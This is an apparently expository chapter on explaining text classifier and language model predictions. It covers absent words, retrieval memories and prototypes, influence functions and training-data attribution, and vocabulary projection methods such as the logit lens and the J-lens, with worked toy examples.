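*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* describes a more controlled case. The researchers made 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes. Every sentence in one class contained "John", and every sentence in the other had "James" in its place. They trained 200 copies of RoBERTa-base on these sentences with different random seeds, kept copies with equivalent accuracy, and explained their predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation. The name got nearly all the relevance, and the explanations agreed almost perfectly across copies.

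They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. RoBERTa could still learn the task perfectly. To measure how well the copies agreed, they correlated each copy's scores for a sentence with the average scores of the other copies. For the class without "John", this correlation fell to around 0.7. Relevance was spread more evenly over the sentence, and was highest on average at the beginning, at the end and around the replaced word.

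A correlation of 0.7 is well above the 0 that random scores would give. This makes the result more worrying, because someone who trained several copies to check an explanation would find fair agreement on words that have nothing to do with the rule. The researchers suspect that the network doesn't treat all irrelevant words as equally irrelevant, and that the effect might disappear in longer texts.

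The relevance scores around the replaced word may be partly right, however. Replacing a name with a random word often makes a sentence incoherent, as the researchers acknowledge, and a classifier could learn to detect the incoherence as well as the missing name. They also tried deleting the name, but then the length of the sentence revealed the class. The experiment therefore shows that relevance scores can fail to identify an absent word, but not that every highlight in those sentences was spurious.

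### Extrinsic words

One way to find absent words that matter is to generate texts close to the input and see which added words change the label. In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) call words added this way extrinsic and the input's own words intrinsic.

Their method XPROA relies on an autoencoder, which pairs a network that turns a text into a vector with one that turns a vector back into a text. XPROA first searches 20,000 real texts for the 20 nearest to the input among those the classifier puts in the opposite class. It draws a line between the vectors of two of these texts and turns about ten points along the line into new texts. From each point whose text still falls in the opposite class, it draws another line to the input's vector and generates texts along that line too. The new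 texts from the opposite class that are nearest to the input become the starting points for the next round, and the rounds repeat until XPROA finds nothing nearer or reaches a set limit. It keeps at most 400 texts, the nearest from each class.

XPROA then scores words much as LIME does, by fitting a linear formula to the classifier's outputs and giving more weight to texts near the input. Unlike LIME, it can also score words that are not in the input, because its texts include such words while LIME's are only shortened versions of the input.

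Cai and colleagues applied XPROA to the review "the desserts were very bland", which a neural network had labelled negative with a probability of 0.99. XPROA ranked "bland" as the most important word in the review and gave "good", "sausage" and "rooms" as the extrinsic words.

"Sausage" exposed a fault in the classifier, although it looks like an error by XPROA. The classifier labelled one generated text, "the sausage were very good", as negative. It called "the rooms were very good" positive with a confidence of only 0.56, compared with 0.91 for the same sentence about desserts. Cai and colleagues checked the training data and found fewer than 20 occurrences of each word in 20,000 reviews. "Sausage" was more than four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, and "rooms" was about twice as common, so the classifier had probably learned both as signs of a bad review.

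This is useful for debugging, but it doesn't explain why the dessert review was labelled negative. Adding "sausage" would push the score further towards negative, so the label can't depend on the word's absence. An absent word can help explain a label only if adding it would count against that label, as adding "good" would here.

### Editing real texts instead

XPROA's explanations depend heavily on its autoencoder, which is itself a network that nobody can interpret. With a less suitable autoencoder, the texts XPROA generated to explain the label of "stay the hell away from this book" included "where is jamie lee s a?". Cai and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, XPROB, which they later revised and tested on newer classifiers in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (2024).

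XPROB takes 80 stored texts from the opposite class, chosen for the words they share with the input, and works the input's words into them one at a time. For each word w, it tries every position and may overwrite some of the words there. It chooses the edit with the highest value of

P(w | word before) · P(w | word after) / eʳ,

where r is the number of words overwritten. The probabilities come from counting word pairs in the stored texts. Edited texts go into the next round, so reviews from the opposite class gradually come to resemble the input, and XPROB fits the same kind of linear formula to the results.

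For the dessert review, XPROB's extrinsic words were "great", "delicious" and "excellent", which make more sense to a reader than "sausage". But many of the generated texts don't make sense, such as "were the very bland: desserts" and "the desserts are very delicious too bland", because XPROB uses only one word of context on each side of an edit. The classifier classified the second text as positive, so "delicious" could outweigh "bland" even when both words were present.

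Cai and colleagues tested their explanations by masking words that supported a label and inserting words that opposed it. For restaurant reviews classified by BERT, an encoder from 2018, this lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.76 with XPROB, 0.77 with XPROA and 0.37 with LIME. XPROB took about one second per explanation and XPROA about nine. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the extrinsic words give their methods an advantage over LIME, which has none to insert. The test also provides little evidence that the original label depended on a word's absence, since inserting "delicious" into a complaint would probably lower the confidence either way. The choice of words still matters, because XSPELLS, an older method that also supplies outside words, lowered the confidence by only 0.23. All the texts were short, and there were only two classes.

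### The reply from attribution

Defenders of attribution can reply that a better question would bring out the absence without any memory. One candidate is the contrastive question, which works for two labels just as it does for two possible next words. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), the example is a biography that a classifier assigns to a dentist, and the explanation depends on whether the alternative is an accountant or a surgeon. If h is the encoder's vector for the biography and u is the dentist's row of the final matrix minus the surgeon's, then

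C(h) = (u uᵀ / uᵀu) · h

keeps only the part of h that separates the two occupations. Masking a word and measuring the change in the dentist's share of the two probabilities shows how much that word contributed to the choice.

This sharpens the explanation, but the credit still goes to words in the biography, because the contrast introduces an absent label but no absent word. The same happens when a model predicts the next word. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, asked why a model continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" instead of "crying", and the explanation was "dog", a word in the prompt. With two classes, contrast may change almost nothing. Eberle and colleagues found an agreement of 0.99 between contrastive and ordinary relevance scores in two-class sentiment tasks, perhaps because ordinary scores already weigh one class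 against the only alternative. Asking "why not the John class?" would therefore probably not have helped in the John experiment.

Counterfactual questions do better, because they ask what change to the input would change the label. Dhurandhar and colleagues search for the smallest addition δ that does this, by minimising

c · max{f_t(x + δ) − maxᵢ≠ₜ fᵢ(x + δ), −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

The first term falls as some other class overtakes the predicted class t, up to a margin κ. The remaining terms keep the addition small, and an optional term uses an autoencoder to keep the result realistic. The method was tested on handwritten digits, invoices and brain scans. For text, a developer could try each word of the vocabulary in each position. With a ten-word sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this would take 500,000 runs of the model, which is a lot of computation but would very likely find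 "John".

Hesse and colleagues object that many counterfactual methods swap content, which removes something as well as adding something. If the label changes when "John" replaces "today", the cause could be the added "John" or the missing "today". In a text, the developer can check which by trying other words in the same place. If only "John" changes the label, the deletion of "today" wasn't responsible.

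Their own solution applies ordinary attribution to inputs from other classes. To explain the class without "John", a developer would take sentences that contain "John" and score their words for the class without it. "John" should then get a negative score. Hesse and colleagues demonstrated this with images that a small network sorted by whether they contained a green pixel. Integrated gradients gave no sign that green mattered in images without it, but marked the green pixel as negative evidence in images that had one. This approach takes more computation, about twice as much in the skin-lesion experiment.

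### When is a memory necessary?

These replies show that explaining an absence does not always require a memory, but they do not refute the original argument, because the missing word still has to come from outside the text being explained. It can come from the vocabulary, which every text classifier already has, or from a few examples of another class.

For the dessert review, the explanation needs no outside word, because "bland" accounts for the label. Naming "delicious" explains what would have changed the label, which is a separate question. For a sentence without "John", the explanation does need an outside word, but a memory that returns similar items would be a poor place to look, because the sentence's nearest neighbours are likely to lack "John" too. XPROA and XPROB avoid this problem by searching the opposite class.

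A neutral review is harder to explain, because no single word is missing. Naming "delicious" would be arbitrary when "awful" would do just as well, so the explanation needs a concept, such as the lack of any praise or complaint. The missing evidence may also be a phrase, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word combinations. A store of real phrases would shorten that list considerably. XPROB's results suggest the store needn't be very large, since its insertions and maskings lowered one classifier's confidence by 0.54 with 5,000 stored texts and by 0.59 with 80,000. The store is convenient but not necessary, because a language model could propose likely phrases instead.

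Explaining a prediction requires a memory when the classifier itself uses one to compute the label, as Ruggeri and colleagues' detector of unfair clauses does with its legal rationales. Stored training texts are also necessary to explain where a classifier's learned patterns came from. Running the classifier on new sentences could reveal that the word "sausage" made its prediction about a restaurant more negative, but Cai and colleagues had to count words in the training reviews to find out why.

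## How does retrieval from a memory explain a prediction?

A classifier with a built-in memory compares each text with the stored items, mixes the best matches into one vector, and uses that vector to choose a label. Developers usually show the items with the largest weights in that mixture as the explanation.

### A lookup, step by step

The formulas here come from *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015). The encoder turns the input into a vector u, called the query, and each memory item into a vector mᵢ. Suppose the review about slow service and good soup becomes (1, 2), and the memory holds "great food" at (1, 1), "long wait" at (2, 0) and "the menu" at (0, −1).

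Each item's score is the inner product u · mᵢ, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. "Great food" scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, "long wait" scores 2 and "the menu" scores −2. The softmax turns the scores into weights:

pᵢ = e^(u · mᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(u · mⱼ).

The weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The model uses them to form a weighted sum,

o = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ,

where cᵢ is a second vector for item i. The model can learn cᵢ separately from mᵢ, because what makes an item easy to find may differ from what it should contribute. If the two are the same, as we'll assume, o is (1.26, 0.72). The model then adds the query back and classifies the sum:

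class probabilities = softmax(W(o + u)).

Here o + u is (2.26, 2.72). If W is the identity matrix, the first number is the negative score and the second is the positive score. The gap of 0.46 gives the positive class a probability of 0.61.

### When is a high weight evidence of use?

The memory made the classifier less sure of the positive label. The query alone, (1, 2), has a gap of 1 and would have given that label a probability of 0.73. Nearly the whole effect of the memory comes from "long wait", which changes the gap by 0.27 × (0 − 2), or −0.54. "Great food" adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't change the gap, but a developer would probably display it next to this prediction, with its weight of 0.73.

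If "great food" is deleted, the softmax raises the weight of "long wait" to 0.98, the gap falls to −0.98 and the label changes to negative. So "great food" mattered mainly because it kept the weight of "long wait" down. The retrieval weight measures neither an item's direct contribution nor the effect of removing it.

A high weight is therefore evidence that the model used an item only if the item's vector goes into computing the label and the label's score depends on that vector. In Card and colleagues' classifier the weight is enough, because each training example contributes only its own label. The weight is not enough in a memory network, partly because adding the query vector u back lets the final layer reach an answer from the query alone. Nti's classifier did much the same when it kept its accuracy with its memory erased.

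If the lookup runs alongside a finished classifier, even a weight of 0.99 is evidence only that the retrieved item resembles the input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that even for this weaker claim, the similarity should come from the encoder that feeds the prediction. With any other encoder, the list shows what that encoder represents as similar.

### Softmax, sigmoid or top-k

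Developers can turn scores into weights in other ways. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), gives each item a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on that item's score, s. Top-k selection keeps the k highest scores and sets the remaining weights to 0.

| | Score | Softmax | Sigmoid | Top 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great food" | 3 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1 |
| "long wait" | 2 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0 |
| "the menu" | −2 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0 |
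| Probability of positive | | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The label depends on the choice, at least for this fixed W. (In practice, developers train W together with the weighting function, so the labels would differ less.)

Softmax weights always add up to 1, like shares of the credit, and they depend only on the differences between scores. If all three scores were 10 points lower, "great food" would still have a weight of 0.73, although nothing in the memory would fit the review. Its sigmoid weight would fall to about 0.001, so a reader could see that the search had failed. But with the sigmoid, many poor matches in a large memory can outweigh a good one. A thousand items like "the menu" would have a combined weight of 119.

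Top-k selection gives a list short enough to read in full. With k = 2 and a softmax over the two selected items, the weights in the example hardly change. However, the selection step passes no gradient to the items it leaves out, so training can't learn directly from them, and a tiny change in a score can push an item off the list.

### From memory networks to nearest neighbours

Earlier memory networks picked the single best item at each step, and developers had to mark the correct items in the training data. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' version used a softmax, which made the whole lookup differentiable, so the model could be trained from errors in the final answer alone.

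The memory used by Sukhbaatar and colleagues held the sentences of a short story that came with each question, so it was not yet a store shared by all inputs. In one story, Sam picks up an apple in the kitchen, goes to the bedroom and drops it, and the question is where the apple is. No single sentence gives the answer, so the model repeats the lookup, using u + o as the next query. On questions that required two supporting sentences, they report error rates of 62% with one lookup, 16% with two and 14% with three. Repeated lookups also make the explanation longer, since each one has its own list of weights.

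Wang, Hamza and Song (2017), in *k-Nearest Neighbor Augmented Neural Networks for Text Classification*, used the training set as the memory. Their motivating example is a business story about IBM and Kodak making image sensors together. An ordinary network labeled it science and technology, a category in which 1,166 training stories mentioned IBM, compared with 278 in business. One of those 278 reported the same deal, and a classifier that could retrieve that story would have a good chance of labeling the new one correctly.

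Their classifier first finds a few training texts with BM25, a search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The encoder turns each neighbour into a vector h′ₖ, and a version of the cosine gives it a weight sₖ, without a softmax. The classifier then computes

ŷ = Σₖ sₖy′ₖ  and  ĥ = Σₖ sₖh′ₖ,

where y′ₖ is the neighbour's label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The final layer receives the input's own vector, ŷ and ĥ side by side. Note that shared words decide which texts the network gets to compare, so a text that makes the same point in different words may never become a neighbour.

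On a validation set of news stories, accuracy was 91.9% with the input's vector alone, 91.5% with only the neighbours' labels and 94.6% with all three parts. The memory helped on average, but at least 86% of the stories must have received the correct label both with and without it. For those stories, a displayed neighbour may have made no difference.

### Prototypes instead of training texts

That training set had 118,000 news stories, too many for anyone to read through. Prototype models replace a memory of that size with a much smaller set of learned vectors. ProtoryNet, from *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020), is one example. It matches single sentences because a long review with praise for the food and complaints about the waiter and the bill has no obvious match among whole reviews.

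A sentence encoder turns the sentence at position t into a vector eₜ of 512 numbers. ProtoryNet compares it with each prototype pₖ, of which there are 200 at the start:

s = exp(−d(eₜ, pₖ) / 10),

where d is the distance between the two vectors. The similarity s is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. ProtoryNet then keeps only the highest similarity for each sentence and sets the other 199 to 0. Hong and colleagues call the winner the active prototype. This is top-1 selection, and they keep it trainable by approximating it with a softmax over similarities multiplied by a million or more.

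A review of four sentences is now four rows, each containing one number at the position of its active prototype. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in order, takes these rows as input, and a few final layers turn its output into a label. The LSTM never receives the review's own vectors, so the classifier can predict a label only from what it retrieves from memory.

During training, Hong and colleagues repeatedly match each prototype to the nearest training sentence. After training, they run each prototype through the model on its own to get its sentiment score. A reader can then follow a review sentence by sentence and see where its tone changes.

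Restricting each sentence to one prototype lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On six sets of reviews, the best version of ProtoryNet was on average 1.9 points less accurate than DistilBERT, a compact encoder of the time. Another version saved computation by leaving the sentence encoder untrained. On Yelp reviews of 25 words or more, it was more accurate than ProSeNet, an older model that matches whole texts (94.9% against 93.1%), but on shorter reviews it was less accurate (86.3% against 94.3%).

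Many of the 200 prototypes were unnecessary. In a model for Amazon reviews, 92 were not the closest match for any validation sentence, while one was the closest match for more than 40% of the sentences. Hong and colleagues removed the rarely used prototypes and retrained the later layers. Depending on the dataset, 7 to 23 prototypes were enough to keep the same accuracy.

An auditor can easily read 23 sentences, but having so few prototypes makes each match less informative. If two sentences in five have the same active prototype, a reader learns little about any of them from knowing the prototype. The LSTM also receives the exact similarity, and it may use the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 in ways that a reader can't see from the prototype's text. The matching remains just as hard to explain, since the encoder has 256 million parameters and the rest of the model has about 68,000.

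### Similarity and influence

Retraining the model without an item would show its influence, but this is too slow for more than a few items. Influence functions estimate that influence without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

Let L(z) be the loss on example z, a number that is high when the model predicts z's label badly. Koh and Liang imagine giving z slightly more weight in training and work out how the best parameters would move. They then work out how that movement would change the loss on the text x whose prediction is in question. Removing z from a training set of n examples is the same as lowering its weight by 1/n, and it changes the loss on x by about

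(1/n) · ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z changes with each parameter. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move from their trained values in each direction. A positive result means that the loss on x would rise without z in the training data, so z supported the prediction.

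Koh and Liang use logistic regression, a simple classifier without hidden layers, to compare influence with nearest-neighbour search. In logistic regression, the influence of z contains the factor 1 − P(z's correct label). Suppose two stored reviews are equally similar to the input, but the model gives the first one's correct label a probability of 0.99 and the second one's 0.6. Their factors are 0.01 and 0.4, so the second review has 40 times the influence before H⁻¹ is applied. H⁻¹ then reduces the influence of examples whose loss many other examples share. A stored review identical to the input can therefore have almost no influence. An example can also count against a prediction of its own class. Koh and Liang found a handwritten 7 that made their model less confident about another 7.

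For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. But the derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training reached the bottom, and neither holds for a large neural network. H is also far too big to invert directly. Many researchers therefore use scores that take less computation. TracIn, as *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes it, takes the inner product ∇L(x) · ∇L(z) at several saved stages of training and adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate at each stage. This is also a similarity search, but it compares how two texts would change the model instead of how the model represents them. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a compressed method of this family now works on models with 70 billion parameters.

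Even an accurate estimate may not give a single answer about what would have happened. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used MAGIC, which traces each document's effect back through the entire training run. The scores depended on the order in which the model saw the documents, so the researchers repeated the analysis with five random seeds.

### Retrieving training text for a language model

Language models train on far more text than classifiers do, so the similarity measures that need the least compute are especially attractive. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the complete training data of three open models. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and its training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

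OLMoTrace looks for passages of the model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. An index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a passage, the system finds where the passage would fall in this order and checks the entries on either side. It keeps the longest and rarest matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks the documents with BM25. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. For example, when a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, and a user could open the source to judge its reliability.

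The matches are useful for checking facts, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as causes of the answer or evidence for it. Other writers are less careful. For example, *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, 2025) describes similarity search as a way to identify the "most influential" training samples.

*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro et al., 2026) tested how often the training documents most similar to a prompt are also the most influential. The study gave six small language models 100 prompts each and ranked 100,000 training documents by similarity, using BM25, and by influence, using an approximation of influence functions. For OLMo2-1B, the two lists of the top 100 documents had 11% in common. Chance would give 0.1%, so the measures are related, but most documents on the BM25 list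 were not on the influence list. For a question about opening locked doors, BM25 ranked an irrelevant document about Scrum, a project management method, third, while its rank by influence was 9,772.

Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to find candidates and influence to refine the list. This would save a lot of computing time, since calculating influence for one prompt took about an hour on 16 graphics processors. In their results, however, BM25 easily found documents that shared the prompt's words but missed many influential ones. Only about 65% of the 100 most influential documents were among BM25's top 20,000, so a filter that kept this fifth of the collection would lose about a third of them.

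Different types of attribution method often rank documents differently, which is a further reason for caution. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For methods of the same type, such as two that use gradients, the predictions were often more than 75% correct. Between types, only word overlap and general-purpose text embeddings exceeded 65%. They advise against using one type to pre-filter for another. They studied generated text and note that simpler classification tasks might behave differently.

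Benchmarks have not shown which type is better. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Many of these benchmarks score a method on whether it finds documents known to support a fact. But a document can state the fact and still have had little influence if thousands of others state it too.

### Which words in the item mattered?

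If searching the memory with the soup review returns a 200-word review of another restaurant, a further step is still needed to pick out the words that mattered, either in that review or in the input.

With simple encoders, the score itself can be divided among words. In the plainest version of Sukhbaatar and colleagues' model, an item's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. If "great" is (0, 1) and "food" is (1, 0), they contribute 2 and 1 to the score of 3. BM25 also adds up a separate amount for each shared word w. For a word that occurs once in the query, the amount is

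IDF(w) · n / (n + k(1 − b + b · length / average length)),

where n counts how often the document contains w, IDF(w) is larger for rarer words, and k and b are constants that the developer sets. Transformers mix information between words, so their scores have no such exact division.

Attribution can explain why an item was retrieved. A developer can apply any of the usual methods to the retrieval score, for example by deleting "good" from the soup review and measuring how far the score of "great food" falls. The result explains the label only as far as the match affected the label, so a full explanation has to show both how the words affected the match and how the match affected the label.

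The search itself can also use relevance scores. Poché and colleagues describe a method by Kenny and Keane that computes relevance scores for every training example and retrieves the examples whose scores are closest to the input's. The match then depends on which features influenced the model's predictions.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, mark words inside the retrieved training examples. They take the gradient of each example's influence with respect to its own words. If a classifier has wrongly learned that exclamation marks signal toxic tweets, the method could retrieve "shut up!" and highlight the "!". To find patterns across many examples, they count the words that most often rank highest. Alternatively, they train a small word-based classifier to tell the highest-ranked training examples from the lowest-ranked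 and inspect its largest weights.

The test of these methods used film reviews that contained a numerical rating such as "8/10", and a classifier built on BERT. A method succeeded for a review if a number from 1 to 10 appeared among its top five words. Gradients on the input alone succeeded for 64% of the reviews and integrated gradients for 78%. Retrieving influential examples and counting all their words equally never succeeded, so a list of examples may reveal little without a further step. The combined methods succeeded for between 48% and 99% of the reviews. The best of them used plain similarity search, followed by the small word-based classifier.

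Pezeshkpour and colleagues also changed the ratings to see whether the classifier relied on them. Reversing a rating changed the label of 34% to 38% of the reviews, depending on how extreme the new rating was, and deleting it changed only 9%. A method that names a rating for 99% of reviews may therefore be picking up what the retrieved reviews have in common, whether or not the rating decided the label.

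## Can the vocabulary serve as the memory?

A language model needs its output matrix, which contains an output vector for each word in its vocabulary, to predict the next word. A developer can search this matrix for salient words without building a separate memory or labeling its items. Researchers call this search vocabulary projection. Its best-known form is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020.

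### Reading a vector as words

The logit lens treats an internal vector h as if it came from the last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where W is the output matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling step, which the examples here leave out. Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, and that after some layer the vector at the end of the soup review is (1, 2).

| Word | Output vector | Score for (1, 1) | Score for (1, 2) | Probability for (1, 2) |
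|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delicious" | (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 0.66 |
| "tasty" | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 0.24 |
| "slow" | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.09 |
| "menu" | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0.004 |

The lens returns "delicious" and "tasty", neither of which the reviewer wrote. At the last layer, the lens's scores are the model's prediction of the next word. The model never computes these scores at earlier layers, so a high score there is evidence only that the vector resembles a word's vector. The method also requires a model that predicts words, because a classifier whose output matrix has one row per class can return only class names.

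Each layer adds to the vector, so a word's final score is a sum of separate contributions. Ferrando and colleagues write it as one term for the input word's own vector, one for each attention head and one for each feed-forward block. A developer can therefore project a single component's output onto the vocabulary. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes an internal feature that researchers interpret as standing for food because its best matches include "Food" and "food".

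### Feed-forward layers as memories

In 2021, Geva and colleagues argued that the feed-forward blocks of a Transformer already work like a memory. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, slightly simplified, a block computes

FFN(x) = Σᵤ g(x · kᵤ) · vᵤ,

where x is the token's current vector. Each kᵤ is a key, which detects a pattern in the input, and each vᵤ is the value stored with it. The function g turns the match between x and the key into an activation, which sets how much of the value the block adds to x.

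Suppose x is (1, 1) before the block, so that "delicious", "tasty" and "slow" are tied at 2. The first key is (0.5, 0.5), which gives a match of 1, and its value is (0, 1). The second key is (−1, 0), which gives a match of −1. If g turns negative matches into 0, the second value contributes nothing, and the block's output is (0, 1). Adding this to x gives (1, 2), as in the table. Projecting the value (0, 1) by itself gives 2 for "delicious", 1 for "tasty" and 0 for the other two words. These are the amounts by which the block raised their scores, so this value promotes words for good food. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that Geva and colleagues, in work from 2021 and 2022, showed that what feed-forward blocks add in real models also promotes recognisable concepts.

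The model uses this memory to make its prediction, since deleting the first value would leave the three words tied again. The entries' weights also don't have to add up to a fixed total. In the softmax memory of the previous section, deleting "great food" raised the weight of "long wait", but here deleting one entry leaves the other activations in the block unchanged.

However, the entries contain no text. Projecting a value through the output matrix helps interpret it, but finding out what a key detects requires looking for inputs that activate it. There are also many entries. A block typically has four times as many as there are numbers in the token's vector, so a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers has more than 16,000 per layer. Later layers can also transform or cancel what a value adds, so the projection shows only the value's direct contribution.

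### Projecting gradients

Gradients have so far served to score the words of the input. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, turn them into vocabulary words instead. They start from the gradient that training uses to update a matrix M. For a text of n tokens, it is

∂L/∂M = Σᵢ xᵢᵀδᵢ,

where L is the loss, xᵢ is the vector that enters the matrix at token i, and δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to what comes out. The whole gradient thus consists of n pairs of vectors, and a reader can inspect these instead of thousands of rows. For the matrix of keys, Katz and colleagues project the xᵢ, and for the matrix of values the δᵢ, because these have the same length as the output vectors.

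The δᵢ contain words because of how the backward pass begins. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the words' output vectors. Each coefficient is the word's probability, minus 1 if the word is the target. Suppose we train the four-word model to output "slow" when the vector is (1, 2). The coefficients are 0.66 for "delicious", 0.24 for "tasty", −0.91 for "slow" and 0.004 for "menu", and the sum is about (−1.58, 1.57). Projecting this sum onto the vocabulary gives 3.1 for "delicious" and −3.2 for "slow". Training moves against the gradient, so it makes "slow" more likely and "delicious" less likely.

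Katz and colleagues call the resulting update "imprint and shift". It adds the block's inputs to the keys or subtracts them, which changes how strongly the keys respond to similar text. It also shifts the values towards the target word. In their example, a model learns to continue "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The gradient of the keys projects to "team", and the gradient of the values moves the values towards "Paris".

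The words from a gradient describe what the model would learn from an example, which makes Backward Lens closer to the study of training influence than to an account of one prediction. The formula also helps to explain TracIn, which scores a training example by multiplying two loss gradients. For one matrix and one token from each text, the product is

(x · x′)(δ · δ′).

A stored example therefore scores high only if both its internal vector and its error resemble the input's. As with influence functions, the score is close to zero if the model already predicts the example's label with near certainty.

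### Correcting for the layer

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a word in the same direction as the last layer. Suppose the later layers of the toy model swap the two numbers in a vector. A middle-layer vector of (2, 1) will become (1, 2) and the model will predict "delicious", but the logit lens applied to (2, 1) returns "slow". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites findings that the method favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails altogether on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

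An earlier remedy, the tuned lens of 2023, trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure instead what the later layers do on average. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the matrix

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t.

Each entry of J measures how a tiny change in one number of h_t, the layer's vector at token t, affects one number of the final vector at the same or a later token t′. Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic average these effects over tokens and over 1,000 texts. The readout is then softmax(W · norm(Jh)). In the toy model, J swaps the two numbers, so (2, 1) correctly gives "delicious". If J leaves h unchanged, the formula is the same as the logit lens.

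The J-lens is closely related to input attribution. Apart from the rescaling, a word's score is the inner product of h and Jᵀu, where u is the word's output vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that Jᵀu is the direction that raises the word's score fastest on average. The J-lens therefore computes gradient times input at an inner layer for every word in the vocabulary, but with a gradient averaged over other texts. It shows which words a vector generally makes the model more likely to say, which may differ from the vector's effect in the text being explained.

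Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses using six sets of prompts they wrote. Each prompt required the model to work out a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found these words most reliably on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer. On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens returned "red" from about 38% of the way through the network, while the J-lens returned "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn.

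The size of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens can depend on where the researcher cuts off the list. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two on Minerva-7B, counting a word as found if it ranked in the top ten. The J-lens found four words that the logit lens missed, but it ranked them only 8th or 9th, while the logit lens ranked them between 17th and 21st. Gurnee and colleagues found that neither lens gave meaningful words in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model they studied. They don't know whether those layers contain no such content or the J-lens fails to read it.

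### Does the model use the words?

The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the model's answer, "8", but the J-lens returned it in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of the vector that lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, and the model answered "6". Attribution could have highlighted "spins" and "webs", but it couldn't have scored "spider", the word that led to the answer, because it wasn't in the prompt.

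They repeated this on 50 prompts of the same kind. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model used the intermediate word before it had computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

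Other words were readable but made no difference to the task. With eight passages in different languages, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the name of the passage's language with another, such as "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been equally readable in both tasks, so a developer could not have told from the list alone which task depended on it.

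In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell to nearly zero, but sentiment classification was essentially unaffected. So the lens could return "delicious" for the soup review even if the positive label didn't depend on that word. Because the test spared likely outputs, which probably included the class names, it doesn't show that sentiment labels are independent of every readable word. The result still suggests that the lens is better suited to explaining multi-step answers than simple classifications.

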